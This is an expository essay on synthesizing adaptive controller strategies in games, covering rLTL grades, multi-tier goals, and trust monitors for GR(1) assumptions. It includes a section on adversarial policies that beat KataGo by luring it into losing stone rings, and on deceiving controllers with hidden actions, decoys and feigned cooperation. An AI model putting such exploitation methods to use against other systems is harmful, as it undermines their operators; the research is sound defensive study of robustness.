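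3. It combines each parity automaton with the arena. A position in the resulting parity game consists of a position in the arena and a state of the automaton. The controller wins a play of this game exactly when the original play has a value of at least b.
4. It solves each parity game, which yields a winning region and a winning strategy that needs no memory beyond the automaton's state.
5. It combines the solutions. During play, the controller runs all the automata side by side, finds the highest value whose winning region contains the present position, and makes the move that this value's winning strategy prescribes.

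In the six-position game, the controller can win the games for 0000, 0001 and 0011 from every position. It can win the game for 0111 only from positions 4 and 5, and it loses the game for 1111 the first time p fails. At position 0 it therefore follows the strategy for 0011. If the environment moves to 4, which is in the winning region for 0111, the controller switches to the strategy for 0111. It doesn't need a separate test for bad moves, and an operator can see at any moment which value it guarantees.

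The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the arena. Ordinary LTL synthesis is a special case of this problem and also requires doubly exponential time in the worst case, so no algorithm could have a lower worst-case complexity. The controller also needs doubly exponential memory in the worst case, as in ordinary synthesis.

Although the computation grows no faster than in ordinary synthesis, the actual amount may be much larger. In *Adaptive Strategies for rLTL Games* (Nayak, 2021), the automaton in step 1 has 5ⁿ + 5 states for a formula with n distinct subformulas, while the usual bound for LTL grows like 2ⁿ. With ten subformulas, that is almost ten million against about a thousand, and the conversion in step 2 magnifies the difference. Anevlavis and colleagues reduced the base from 5 to 3 for a large class of formulas,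 but only for verification, which checks a finished design. Nayak and colleagues report no experiments, so we can't tell from their paper how large a specification the method can handle in practice.

### Giving the environment a chance to slip

The six-position game has a second adaptive strategy, which moves from 0 straight to 2. It guarantees 0011, just as the route through 1 does, and neither player can then gain by changing strategy after any history. But the play never reaches position 1, the only place where the environment could make a bad move. The definition of strongly adaptive strategies is meant to exclude such choices.

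To compare the two routes, Nayak and colleagues summarize each play as a list of five entries. The first is the value the controller enforces at the start, and the next ones are the values it enforces after each bad move. The symbol ⊥ fills the unused entries. The summary is (0011, 0111, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) if the environment makes a bad move at 1, and (0011, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) if it doesn't.

Summaries are ordered lexicographically, with ⊥ as the lowest value, so later entries matter only when the earlier ones are tied. A controller that follows this order therefore never gives up a guaranteed grade in the hope that the opponent will make a bad move.

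A strategy's summary is the lowest among the summaries of its plays, leaving out any play whose summary is only the beginning of another play's summary. Without this exclusion, the minimum would not reflect any opportunities, because the environment can always choose to make no more mistakes. The route through 1 then has the summary (0011, 0111, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥), and the direct route has (0011, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥). An adaptive strategy is strongly adaptive if, after every history, its summary is at least as high as that of any other adaptive strategy.

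In the original apartment, this definition rules out parking before the first visit. The robot must keep returning to the door, though it may wait any length of time between attempts. After the first visit, no further bad move is possible, so even a strongly adaptive robot may park.

The ranking depends on which mistakes are possible, but not on how likely they are. Suppose the controller can guarantee 0001 and has a choice of two rooms. In room X, the environment can make only a mistake worth 0111. In room Y, it can make the same mistake or a smaller one worth 0011. The smaller mistake lowers the summary of the route through Y, so a strongly adaptive controller must choose X, even if experience shows that this environment rarely makes a mistake in X and makes one nine times out of ten in Y.

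### Why there may be no best strategy

An adaptive strategy always exists, but a strongly adaptive one may not. In a floor-plan version of the paper's counterexample, a robot starts in the kitchen, where it can knock at the bedroom door or leave for the hallway, from which it can't return. If it knocks, the occupant either ignores it, which leaves it in the kitchen, or lets it into the bedroom, where it stays. The specification is "always p", where p holds in the bedroom, holds at every other step in the hallway, and never holds in the kitchen or at the door.

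The hallway guarantees 0011, and the bedroom would give 0111. Letting the robot in is therefore a bad move for the occupant, who can make it only if the robot knocks. A robot that knocks n times and then leaves for the hallway is adaptive for any n. But knocking n + 1 times gives the occupant one more chance to let the robot in, and the delay doesn't lower the robot's value because rLTL ignores any finite delay. Knocking forever would give the occupant the most chances, but if the occupant never answers, the robot stays in the kitchen and gets 0000. No strategy is best, because one more knock improves on any finite number of knocks.

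A designer has to choose the number of knocks some other way. If the occupant answers each knock with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the probability of success is 65% with ten knocks and 99% with 44. The designer can then build the limit into the arena by including the number of remaining knocks in the position. In that arena, knocking until no knocks are left and then leaving for the hallway is a strongly adaptive strategy.

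Nayak and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a strongly adaptive strategy exists. It works through the possible summaries from the highest to the lowest and finds the positions where each one is the best achievable. A summary is a rising list of values from a scale of five, so there are only 31. If a summary begins with b and continues with at least one more value, a strategy that achieves it must meet three conditions for as long as the environment makes no mistake:

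- It enforces b.
- It keeps open some way to reach a position where the environment could make the mistake that leads to the rest of the summary.
- It avoids every position where the environment could make a less valuable mistake.

These conditions define one obliging game for each summary. The strong objective is to enforce b, and the weak objective is to reach a position that allows the valuable mistake again and again. The controller must be able to meet both in every game.

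The knocking game fails this test. The occupant can still let the robot in only while the robot is in the kitchen or at the door, and a robot that never leaves those positions gets 0000 unless the occupant answers. So the controller can't both keep that chance open forever and guarantee 0011. Deciding whether a game passes, and computing a strategy when one exists, again takes doubly exponential time.

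### Tiers of harder goals

The five grades of rLTL follow from the form of the specification, and a designer may have more specific preferences. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, let the designer write a list of goals for finite runs, where every run that achieves a harder goal also achieves all the easier ones. As in best-effort synthesis, each goal is enforceable, pending or out of reach after any history. An adaptive strategy in their sense must do the following after every history:

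- enforce the hardest goal that is enforceable;
- among the goals that are still pending, keep open the hardest one that it can keep open without endangering the enforceable goal.

If the environment's help makes a harder goal enforceable, the strategy must enforce that goal from then on. De Giacomo and colleagues base this approach on best-effort strategies, which they regard as adaptive strategies for a single goal. They warn that "adaptive" has very different meanings elsewhere. Their version is closer to Nayak and colleagues' strongly adaptive strategies, because it forbids the controller from needlessly ruling out a better result.

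Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. It starts in Office A and can always reach Offices B, C and D. Labs I and II lie behind secure gates, which the building manager may close at any time because of hazardous materials. The gates are open at the start. There are three goals:

1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II first and Office D afterwards.

At the start, the robot can enforce only the first goal. If it went through the open gates, the manager could close them and lock it in a lab, and Office D would stay dirty. So the robot goes to Office D through the other offices, cleans it, and then cleans Lab II if the gates are still open. This keeps the second goal possible but rules out the third, which the designer wanted most.

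A best-effort strategy for any one of the three goals may do worse. A strategy for the first goal can stay in Office D after cleaning it, even with the gates open. A strategy for the second goal can start with Lab II and get locked in, because the second goal isn't enforceable at that point and a best-effort strategy guarantees success only when the goal is already enforceable.

The algorithm first runs best-effort synthesis for each goal separately. Then, for every pair of an easier and a harder goal, it computes a strategy that enforces the easier one while keeping the harder one possible. During play, the controller checks which goals are enforceable and which are pending, and picks its next move from the matching strategy. The number of games grows with the square of the number of goals. Solving each game still takes doubly exponential time in the length of the goals, but a designer with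 enough processors can solve the games in parallel.

De Giacomo and colleagues state as a theorem that an adaptive strategy always exists for such a list of goals, but the knocking game appears to be a counterexample. Suppose the easier goal is "reach the bedroom or the hallway" and the harder one is "reach the bedroom". However often the occupant has ignored the robot, the robot could knock once more and then leave for the hallway. That would secure the easier goal and keep the harder one open, so the definition requires another knock. But the definition also requires the robot to secure the easier goal, and a robot that always knocks once more may never reach either room.

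In this game their algorithm still returns a safe strategy, but the robot leaves for the hallway without knocking. The algorithm tries for a harder goal only if every possible response either brings the goal closer or puts it out of reach. An ignored knock does neither, since it leaves the robot where it was. Counting the remaining knocks as part of the position solves the problem here too, because each ignored knock then uses up one attempt. With the new strategy, the robot knocks until no attempts are left.

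### More than the value without a mistake

In all these games, the controller exceeds its original guarantee only if the environment does something it could have avoided. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026), in *Beyond Optimality*, study games in which both players move at the same time. In some of them, the controller has a strategy that does better than the game's value against every opponent, which they call hyperoptimal. In their example, the environment hides behind a rock and wants to run home dry, while the controller holds a single snowball. In each round the environment hides or runs, and the controller waits or throws. A throw hits only if the environment is running, and the controller loses 1 if the environment gets home dry. By running with a very small probability in each round, the environment can get home dry with a probability as close to 1 as it likes, so the value of the game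 is −1. But the controller can secretly toss a coin at the start. On heads it never throws, and on tails it throws with a probability of one half in each round. If the environment ever runs, it risks being hit. If it never runs, then half the time the controller never throws and loses nothing. Either way, the controller's expected result is better than −1. The environment doesn't have to make a mistake for this to happen, because it has no optimal strategy in this game. It can still push the result as close to −1 as it likes, so the controller gains no fixed margin. Hyperoptimal strategies can't exist where the opponent has an optimal strategy. The environment always has one in the turn-based games of Nayak and colleagues, so the controller there can get more than the enforceable value only if the environment makes a bad move.

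## Why a feigned mistake does no harm in the model, and what this rests on

An adaptive controller changes its strategy when the environment makes a bad move, so an environment might make one on purpose to provoke that change. Nayak and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but their definitions imply that in the games they study, a deliberate mistake can never leave the controller with less than it could already guarantee. Outside those games, the conclusion depends on five assumptions, each of which can fail.

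### The argument

As before, val(h) is the enforceable value after the history h, and an adaptive strategy σ enforces val(h) from every history.

1. While the controller follows σ, no move by either player lowers the enforceable value. The limit of four bad moves rests on the same fact.
2. A bad move by the environment raises the enforceable value. By definition, val(hv) > val(h).
3. From hv, σ enforces val(hv). The play therefore has at least this value, whatever the environment does next.

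After the bad move, the environment can no longer hold the result down to val(h), as it could before. No step of the argument depends on why the environment made the move, so it loses exactly as much by a deliberate mistake as by the same mistake made accidentally. This loss is measured in the grades of the specification. An environment with other aims may accept the loss, but the controller's guarantee is the same either way.

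A trap needs a second step, in which the environment takes the gain back. The six-position game has no such step, because the environment never gets another turn once the controller has reached position 5. In a larger game the environment might get thousands more turns, but val(hv) already accounts for all of them. If some later reply could take the gain back, the value would not have risen, and the move would not have been bad.

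This settles the case of the bedroom door that can lock behind the robot while its charger is in the kitchen. Suppose that being locked in without the charger is the worst result, staying in the kitchen is better, and cleaning the bedroom and returning is best. If the occupant opens the door but can still lock it once the robot is inside, the robot can guarantee no more than before. Opening the door is then not a bad move, and an adaptive robot stays where it is. If the occupant also hands over the only key, the enforceable value rises to the best grade and the robot goes in. It doesn't have to know whether the occupant gave up the key out of kindness or carelessness, or as part of a plan.

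The argument shows that a feigned mistake cannot reduce what the controller can guarantee, but the controller may still get less than it might have hoped for. Suppose an occupant often makes large mistakes at one door. The occupant could deliberately make a small mistake elsewhere that the robot can use only by leaving that door for good. The robot then gets more than its earlier guarantee, but probably less than it would have got by staying near the door.

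### Secured gains and reliance

A secured gain survives even if the environment turns hostile immediately. Reliance means acting on a forecast that the environment will keep cooperating, and the gain is lost if it stops. For example, a robot that enters the bedroom with the only key has a secured gain, while one that drives through the open door when the occupant holds the key is relying on the occupant to keep cooperating.

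A secured gain begins when the environment makes a move that raises the enforceable value, whereas reliance usually begins when the controller makes a move that lowers it for the chance of a better outcome. In the corridor game, for example, the robot can guarantee a cost of 10 until it enters the lobby, after which it can guarantee nothing. Nayak and colleagues define bad moves for both players, and by the same reasoning entering the lobby is a bad move by the controller. Reliance can also take the form of endless delay. In the knocking game, no single knock lowers the enforceable value, but a robot that knocks forever may end up with the worst grade.

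Within the model, feigned cooperation can push a controller below its guarantee only if the controller itself makes a bad move or forever puts off securing what it could have, and an adaptive strategy does neither. Strongly adaptive strategies are adaptive by definition, so a controller that looks for mistakes is equally safe.

This argument assumes that the controller has the correct enforceable value. The algorithm computes that value from the designer's arena and specification, and the environment may still exploit errors in either one, even if the computation itself is sound.

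### Moves missing from the arena

The algorithm checks each guarantee against every move listed in the arena. Suppose the occupant has a second key that the designer doesn't know about. Handing over the first key then raises the computed value but not the true one, so the robot goes in and the occupant locks the door with the second key.

Game theorists describe such situations as hypergames, a model that Bennett introduced in 1977. A hypergame contains the game that each player believes it is playing. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) distinguishes several levels. At level zero, both players see the true game. At level one, at least one of them is mistaken and neither knows it. At level two, one player knows about the other's mistake and can plan around it, as the occupant with the second key does. Bayesian games,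 the more common model, represent missing information as uncertainty over a list of possible opponents and assume that both players know the list, so they don't fit a robot whose designer never thought of a second key.

Kulkarni and Fu study an attacker who tries to reach a goal and a defender who tries to prevent it. The attacker has some actions that the defender doesn't know about. The defender is thus in the position of a controller with an incomplete arena, and the algorithms they present work out how the attacker can exploit this. Their smallest example has four positions:

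| Position | Who moves | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | the attacker has reached the goal |
| 1 | attacker | the secret action leads to 0 |
| 2 | defender | the defender goes to 1 or 3 |
| 3 | attacker | the play returns to 2 |

The play starts at 2. If the defender always goes to 3, the attacker never reaches the goal. But a defender who doesn't know about the secret action thinks the attacker can't reach the goal from any position, and so regards moving to 1 or 3 as equally safe. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the chance of having avoided 1 after ten turns is less than one in a thousand. The attacker's only deception is to hold back the secret action until the defender goes to 1, where it is decisive. The action is also available at 3, but using it there would only reveal it, and the defender would never go to 1 again.

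Kulkarni and Fu prove that the secret adds no positions from which the attacker is certain to win, because any move that is safe in the true game also looks safe to the mistaken defender, who might happen to choose such a move every time. The secret helps if the attacker only needs to win with probability 1 and the defender plays every apparently safe move with some positive probability.

The advantage was measured in a game of capture the flag on a five-by-five grid. The attacker had to capture two flags, and could jump over walls and cut through fences. Against a defender who knew about these abilities, the attacker could win from 6,133 of the game's 6,388 states, which left the defender 255 safe states. Against a defender who didn't know, the attacker could win from 6,370, which left 18. When the attacker had to take the flags in a fixed order without running into the defender, the defender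 had 156 safe states with this knowledge and 12 without it.

The result matters for adaptive controllers because the definition lets them choose any move that preserves the computed value. In the four-position game, going to 1 and going to 3 both preserve it, so an adaptive defender may do either. Two moves can tie in the model even when one keeps the defender safe and the other leads to defeat.

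A designer can guard against omitting moves from the model by listing more moves than the environment probably has. Kulkarni and Fu prove that giving the attacker more actions never makes a position look safer for the defender. The guarantee then also covers the suspected moves, but the controller recognizes fewer gains. For example, a robot whose model includes a second key will not go in when the occupant hands over the first, even if no second key exists.

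### False labels and decoys

Even if the arena is complete, the controller may be wrong about the current position in it. In Nayak and colleagues' games, each position has labels for the properties that hold there, and the value of a play depends only on those labels. Nayak and colleagues assume that the controller reads the labels correctly. In an apartment, however, the occupant can mislead the controller by swapping the signs on two doors.

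Suppose the apartment in the knocking game also has a closet with no way out, and the occupant has hung the bedroom's sign on it. When the occupant opens this door, the robot takes this for a bad move by the occupant, drives in to secure its gain, and ends with 0000. The closet is a decoy, like a worthless server that network defenders disguise as a valuable one.

The designer can repair the argument by having the controller track every position consistent with its observations and count an improvement as secured only if a single strategy enforces it from all of them. As long as the robot can't rule out the closet, the open door doesn't raise this more cautious value, so the robot goes to the hallway as before. The three steps of the argument hold again with this value in place of the old one.

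The repair requires more computation because the algorithm now works with sets of positions. Six positions form 63 non-empty sets, and twenty form more than a million. The repair also works only for deceptions that the designer has allowed for. If the robot's model doesn't include the possibility of false signs, the robot won't keep the closet on its list.

Kulkarni and Fu point out that the attacker may also be able to use a secret action without revealing it if chance affects the outcome of moves and the defender sees only the resulting positions. The defender may then attribute the result to an action it already knew about.

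### What the specification leaves out

A guarantee covers only what the specification includes. In the knocking game, the specification does not penalize waiting, but a real robot uses time and power while it waits.

Suppose the robot's battery holds 100 units, each knock uses 2, and the trip to the hallway uses 30. The robot has enough charge for 35 knocks and the trip. A strategy that knocks 40 times is adaptive, because the specification doesn't mention the battery, but it leaves the robot stranded in the kitchen. An occupant can strand the robot on purpose by rattling the door handle, if the strategy treats a rattle as a reason to stay a little longer. This is the easiest way to feign cooperation, since rattling the handle commits the occupant to nothing and doesn't change the enforceable value. The harm doesn't show up in the model until the battery is flat.

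If the designer includes the battery charge in the position, the enforceable value falls as soon as the charge drops below 30, so an adaptive strategy must leave before then. But this makes the arena about a hundred times larger, and the robot may still waste all 70 spare units because the specification doesn't reward saving them.

Nayak and colleagues mention two kinds of game with built-in quantities. In energy parity games, the controller must satisfy a yes-or-no condition without ever running out of energy. In mean-payoff parity games, it must satisfy such a condition while maximizing a long-run average. A long-run average would not help here, since no finite number of knocks affects it. Nayak and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, research on such games has concentrated on hostile environments. A designer who wants to limit the loss from waiting therefore has to quantify it, as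 Muvvala and colleagues do with cost budgets.

### Values that are only estimates

The algorithms for adaptive strategies compute enforceable values exactly. Nobody can do this for large games, so the controller has to work with estimates. An opponent's odd move may then raise the estimate without raising the true value. The move may also raise the true value but lead to a position that the controller handles badly, so that it loses the gain through later mistakes.

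The harm this does depends on the largest error, not the average one. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the controller always moves to the position with the highest estimate. It may overrate the position it chooses by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so each move can lower its true enforceable value by up to 2ε. Over 100 moves, the losses can reach 200ε. A program's average error in ordinary games does not bound ε, because a hostile opponent will steer toward the positions where the error is greatest.

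The board game Go isolates this problem. Both players know all the legal moves and see the whole board, and only the result counts. But there are around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so programs estimate their chances of winning with a neural network and improve the estimate by searching ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect the network's weights.

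The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game with an early pass while it was behind on points. A simple rule about passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo itself. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

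The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. KataGo may well have had a winning position for much of that time, but it failed to secure this apparent gain. The attack doesn't depend on a computer's precision. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The same player even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

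Such an adversary gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability, which is how far its strategy falls short of the value of the game against a worst-case opponent. It can't give an upper bound, because there may be a stronger attack that no one has found. Attempts to defend KataGo ran into this problem.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions taken from the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and brought its win rate back to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network,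 in case the original kind was to blame. New adversaries beat all of them:

| Program | Defense | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more again, with newer attacks included | 65,536 | 56% |
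| KataGo, retrained by the researchers | nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. An adversary trained against the program from the nine rounds won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

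Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the captured ring. KataGo's developer makes the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The variations hardly matter to a human player, but each defended program had learned to handle the shapes it had encountered and not the idea behind them. An exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

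Tseng and colleagues found that training against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding a new one. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defenses. They therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

The weakness apparently remained in 2026. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese player Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said in an August livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program nine stones. By his account, the player makes chaotic moves that the program follows passively until it is worn down. A livestream remark is weaker evidence than 1,000 recorded games, but it agrees with the researchers' findings.

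The programs are still hard to beat without such tricks. A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a head start of two stones and won the second game by simplifying the board early to protect that lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move.

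### Plays that affect later plays

Tseng and colleagues also suggest defenses that update a program while its adversaries are still searching for a weakness. KataGo's network didn't change between games, so its adversaries could practice against a fixed target. But a controller that learns from its opponents violates the last assumption behind the no-harm argument, that each play is independent of the others.

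Suppose the robot in the corridor game cleans the bedroom every day. From Monday to Thursday it takes the corridor and sees each time that the occupant is holding the lobby door open. On Friday it concludes that the door is reliable and enters the lobby, and the occupant shuts the door. The robot lost nothing in the first four plays, but they led it to change its strategy for the fifth, and that change harmed it. An opponent can steer a learner across many plays in this way.

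The argument still holds within each play in which the controller uses an adaptive strategy, but the robot didn't use one on Friday. Learning is therefore safe as long as the controller uses it only to choose among strategies that enforce the same value. If two rooms offer the same guarantee, the robot can visit the one where its record shows more mistakes by the occupant. If that record is false, the robot might miss an opportunity, but it keeps its guarantee.

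Kulkarni and Fu limit their analysis to single games for a related reason. An attacker who has used a secret action in one game can't surprise the same defender with it in the next, and they leave open how to model this effect on later games. The controller also reveals information when it switches strategy after a bad move, since the environment can observe its response.

A designer can extend the argument to a whole series by treating it as one long play, with a specification that grades the entire week. A favor on Monday that allows a larger loss on Friday then doesn't raise the enforceable value, so an adaptive controller doesn't treat it as a gain. But the controller must guard against everything the occupant might do all week, and it can't take four days of open doors as evidence about the fifth. So it avoids the trap on Friday but can't benefit from an occupant who really does keep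 the door open every day.

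## Learning which promises the environment keeps

Krishna and colleagues' controller uses the environment's past behavior to forecast which assumptions about it will hold. The controller then plays the strategy that achieves the most if the forecast is right. It is relying on the forecast, because the environment can later deviate from it.

Each assumption in a GR(1) specification is in effect a promise that the play will visit a certain set of positions again and again. When the environment breaks some of these promises, Krishna and colleagues want the controller to meet as many guarantees as the unbroken promises allow.

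The main example is a repeated game of matching pennies. In each round the controller shows heads or tails. The environment sees the choice, then shows heads or tails or sits the round out. The specification has two assumptions, that the environment shows heads infinitely often and that it shows tails infinitely often. In return, the controller must match the environment infinitely often on heads and infinitely often on tails.

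The controller can win this game by waiting. It shows heads until the environment shows heads, then tails until the environment shows tails, and so on. If the environment keeps both promises, every wait ends in a match. If it breaks either promise, the implication still holds. Suppose, however, that the environment stops showing heads and shows tails in every other round. The waiting controller will soon be showing heads forever, with no more matches, although showing tails would bring a match every other round.

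### What counts as non-adversarial

Krishna and colleagues call an environment non-adversarial if it meets two conditions against every graceful controller, that is, every controller that leaves it able to keep all its promises:

1. The set of promises it keeps doesn't depend on the controller's strategy.
2. Against any one controller strategy, there is a fixed limit on the time between visits to each promised set that it keeps visiting.

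The controller knows neither the set nor the limits. In matching pennies, an environment that alternates between tails and sitting out meets both conditions. An environment that always shows the side opposite the controller's breaks the first, because it keeps only the promise about tails if the controller shows heads forever, but keeps both promises if the controller alternates. This environment can also break the second condition, since it shows each side at ever longer intervals if the controller switches sides at ever longer intervals.

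The definition still admits some environments that most people would call hostile. An environment may keep a promise for a million steps and then break it for good, because the time limits apply only to promises that it keeps forever. It may also time its moves to frustrate the controller. In the four-position apartment, an occupant can shut the door each time the robot tries to go through and reopen it immediately. The door is then open at least every second step whatever the robot does, so the occupant meets both conditions. This is a counterexample to Krishna and colleagues' claim that their conditions rule out such timing.

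Their method instead handles hostile timing by computing each strategy against the worst possible timing, so it needs a specification that the controller can win. In the four-position apartment, the winning region is empty, so the method can't start until the designer strengthens the assumption.

### One strategy for each set of promises

Before the play begins, an algorithm computes a library with one strategy for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy delivers as many guarantees as possible if the environment keeps exactly that subset. For matching pennies the library has four entries:

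| Promises kept | Strategy | Matches achieved infinitely often |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails | Wait for each side in turn | On heads and on tails |
| Tails only | Always show tails | On tails |
| Heads only | Always show heads | On heads |
| Neither | Any | None |

The algorithm fills the library as follows:

1. It finds the region W from which the controller has a graceful winning strategy for the original specification.
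2. It goes through all sets of guarantees, from the largest to the smallest. For each one it goes through all sets of assumptions, from the smallest to the largest.
3. For each pair it solves an obliging game. The controller must deliver these guarantees if the environment keeps these assumptions, must stay inside W, and must leave the environment able to keep all the original assumptions.
4. Wherever the controller wins, the algorithm stores the strategy for that position, both for this set of assumptions and for every set that contains it. It never overwrites an earlier entry, because earlier entries deliver at least as many guarantees.

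The controller must stay inside W in case the forecast is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the controller can choose between two moves, and neither delivers any guarantee if the environment keeps only the first of two promises. The moves are therefore equally good under that forecast. But after one of them, the environment can keep both promises while the controller delivers nothing, which violates the original specification, so the algorithm removes that move.

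With m assumptions and n guarantees, there are 2^(m+n) games to solve. Solving them all still takes far less time than computing a single strategy that is graceful and also copes with every combination of broken promises, which takes doubly exponential time by the direct method. The combinations cause this blowup, since Majumdar and colleagues obtain gracefulness for GR(1) in the same asymptotic time as ordinary synthesis. The library still grows quickly, and the Lego forklift, with its 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees, would need 524,288 games.

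### Why no finite record settles the question

Picking an entry from the library requires knowing which promises the environment will keep, and no finite record can establish this. Suppose a monitor, a program that watches the play, issues the verdict after some finite time that a door will open infinitely often. The door may stay shut from then on, which would make the verdict wrong. The opposite verdict would be wrong if the door opened at every later step. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument for the property that an event happens only finitely often. "Infinitely often" is the negation of that property, so the same argument works with the two verdicts exchanged.

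Some other promises are easier to check. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a finite record can refute a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The designer can then rewrite the specification. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses an arbiter designed on the assumption that nobody ever locks its bus. When a lock occurs, an earlier repair method drops this assumption, along with the guarantee that no client gets access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues show that the designer can keep every guarantee by weakening the assumption to "the bus is unlocked again and again". But no finite record can refute the weakened assumption, so a designer who waits for a definite violation will never learn that the environment has stopped keeping it.

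Letting the monitor revise its verdict doesn't solve the problem either, even if it may do so any finite number of times before settling on the right answer. The environment can hold the door open until the verdict is "yes", which must happen eventually because a door that stays open keeps the promise. It can then hold the door shut until the verdict is "no", open it again, and repeat this forever. The door opens infinitely often, so the promise is kept, but the verdict never settles.

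*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) identifies the properties that allow a verdict that settles correctly on every run. They are the finite combinations, using "and" and "or", of properties that a finite record can refute and properties that a finite record can confirm. "Again and again" properties are not among them, and for these the paper offers only a verdict that returns to "yes" infinitely often exactly when the promise holds. A monitor can produce this verdict by answering "yes" whenever the door is open and "no" whenever it is shut, which does not help with forecasting.

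A useful forecast therefore needs a further assumption about the environment. Krishna and colleagues assume a limit on the time between visits. To keep an increasingly patient monitor from settling, an environment would have to make the gaps longer and longer, which the limit rules out.

### A score for each promise

Krishna and colleagues give every assumption A its own monitor, which keeps a score w between 0 and 1 and a decay rate α. The score starts at 1 and the decay rate at some value α₀ below 1. A third number λ, also below 1, stays fixed. At each step the monitor applies one of two rules:

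- If the play is in A, set w = 1 and multiply α by λ.
- Otherwise, multiply w by 1 − α.

If the environment breaks the promise, the score shrinks by the same factor at every step after the last visit and tends to 0. If it keeps the promise with gaps of at most n steps, the score after k visits never falls below (1 − λᵏα₀)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as k grows. The monitor doesn't need n as an input.

The gaps may even grow, as long as they grow more slowly than exponentially in the number of visits. If they grow too fast, the score may never settle. For example, with λ = 0.9 and gaps that double after every visit, the score eventually falls almost to 0 before each visit and then jumps back to 1.

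The decay rate has to shrink, because otherwise the score would keep dipping by the same amount during every gap and would never converge to 1. But this also means that a long record of good conduct keeps the score high long after the conduct has stopped. Krishna and colleagues don't calculate how long, but it follows from their rules. With the values from their experiments, α₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the score takes this long to fall by half after the last visit:

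| Visits before the environment stops | Steps until the score halves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 32 |
| 60 | 770 |
| 100 | 52,000 |
| 200 | 2 billion |

Every step the play spends in A counts as a visit, so an occupant can earn this trust by leaving a door open. At one step per second, a door that stands open for 200 seconds and then stays shut still has a score above one half 60 years later. Game theorists use reputation models to study when a player benefits from building trust in order to abuse it.

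A designer can reduce this effect by choosing λ closer to 1. With λ = 0.99, the score halves about two steps after the last of 60 visits, but it also drops sharply during ordinary gaps until the environment has made hundreds of visits. The designer can also set the decay rate after k visits to α₀/(k + 1). If the gaps between visits are bounded, the score of a kept promise still converges to 1. If visits stop after the 60th, the score halves in 84 steps instead of 770. However, the proof that the whole controller converges uses the λ schedule, under which the decay rate shrinks faster.

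### From scores to strategies

The controller next combines the scores into a probability for every set B of assumptions. At step t it computes

s(B) = (lowest score in B) − max(highest score outside B, γ), where γ = 1/ln(3 + t)

weight(B) = (1 + s(B)) / (1 − s(B))

and divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. A set gets a large weight if every promise in it has a high score and every other promise has a low one. The empty set has a formula of its own, based on an extra monitor that checks whether the environment is keeping any promise at all.

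Suppose that at step 200 of matching pennies the environment has just shown tails and has long since stopped showing heads. The score for tails is then 1, the score for heads is practically 0, and γ is 0.19:

| Set of promises | s | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails only | 0.81 | 9.6 | 93% |
| Heads and tails | −0.19 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Heads only | −1 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0% |

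On each of its turns, the controller draws a set at random with these probabilities and makes the library's move for that set. The term γ prevents a division by zero at the start, when all the scores are 1. It also shrinks so slowly that the controller keeps trying other strategies for a very long time.

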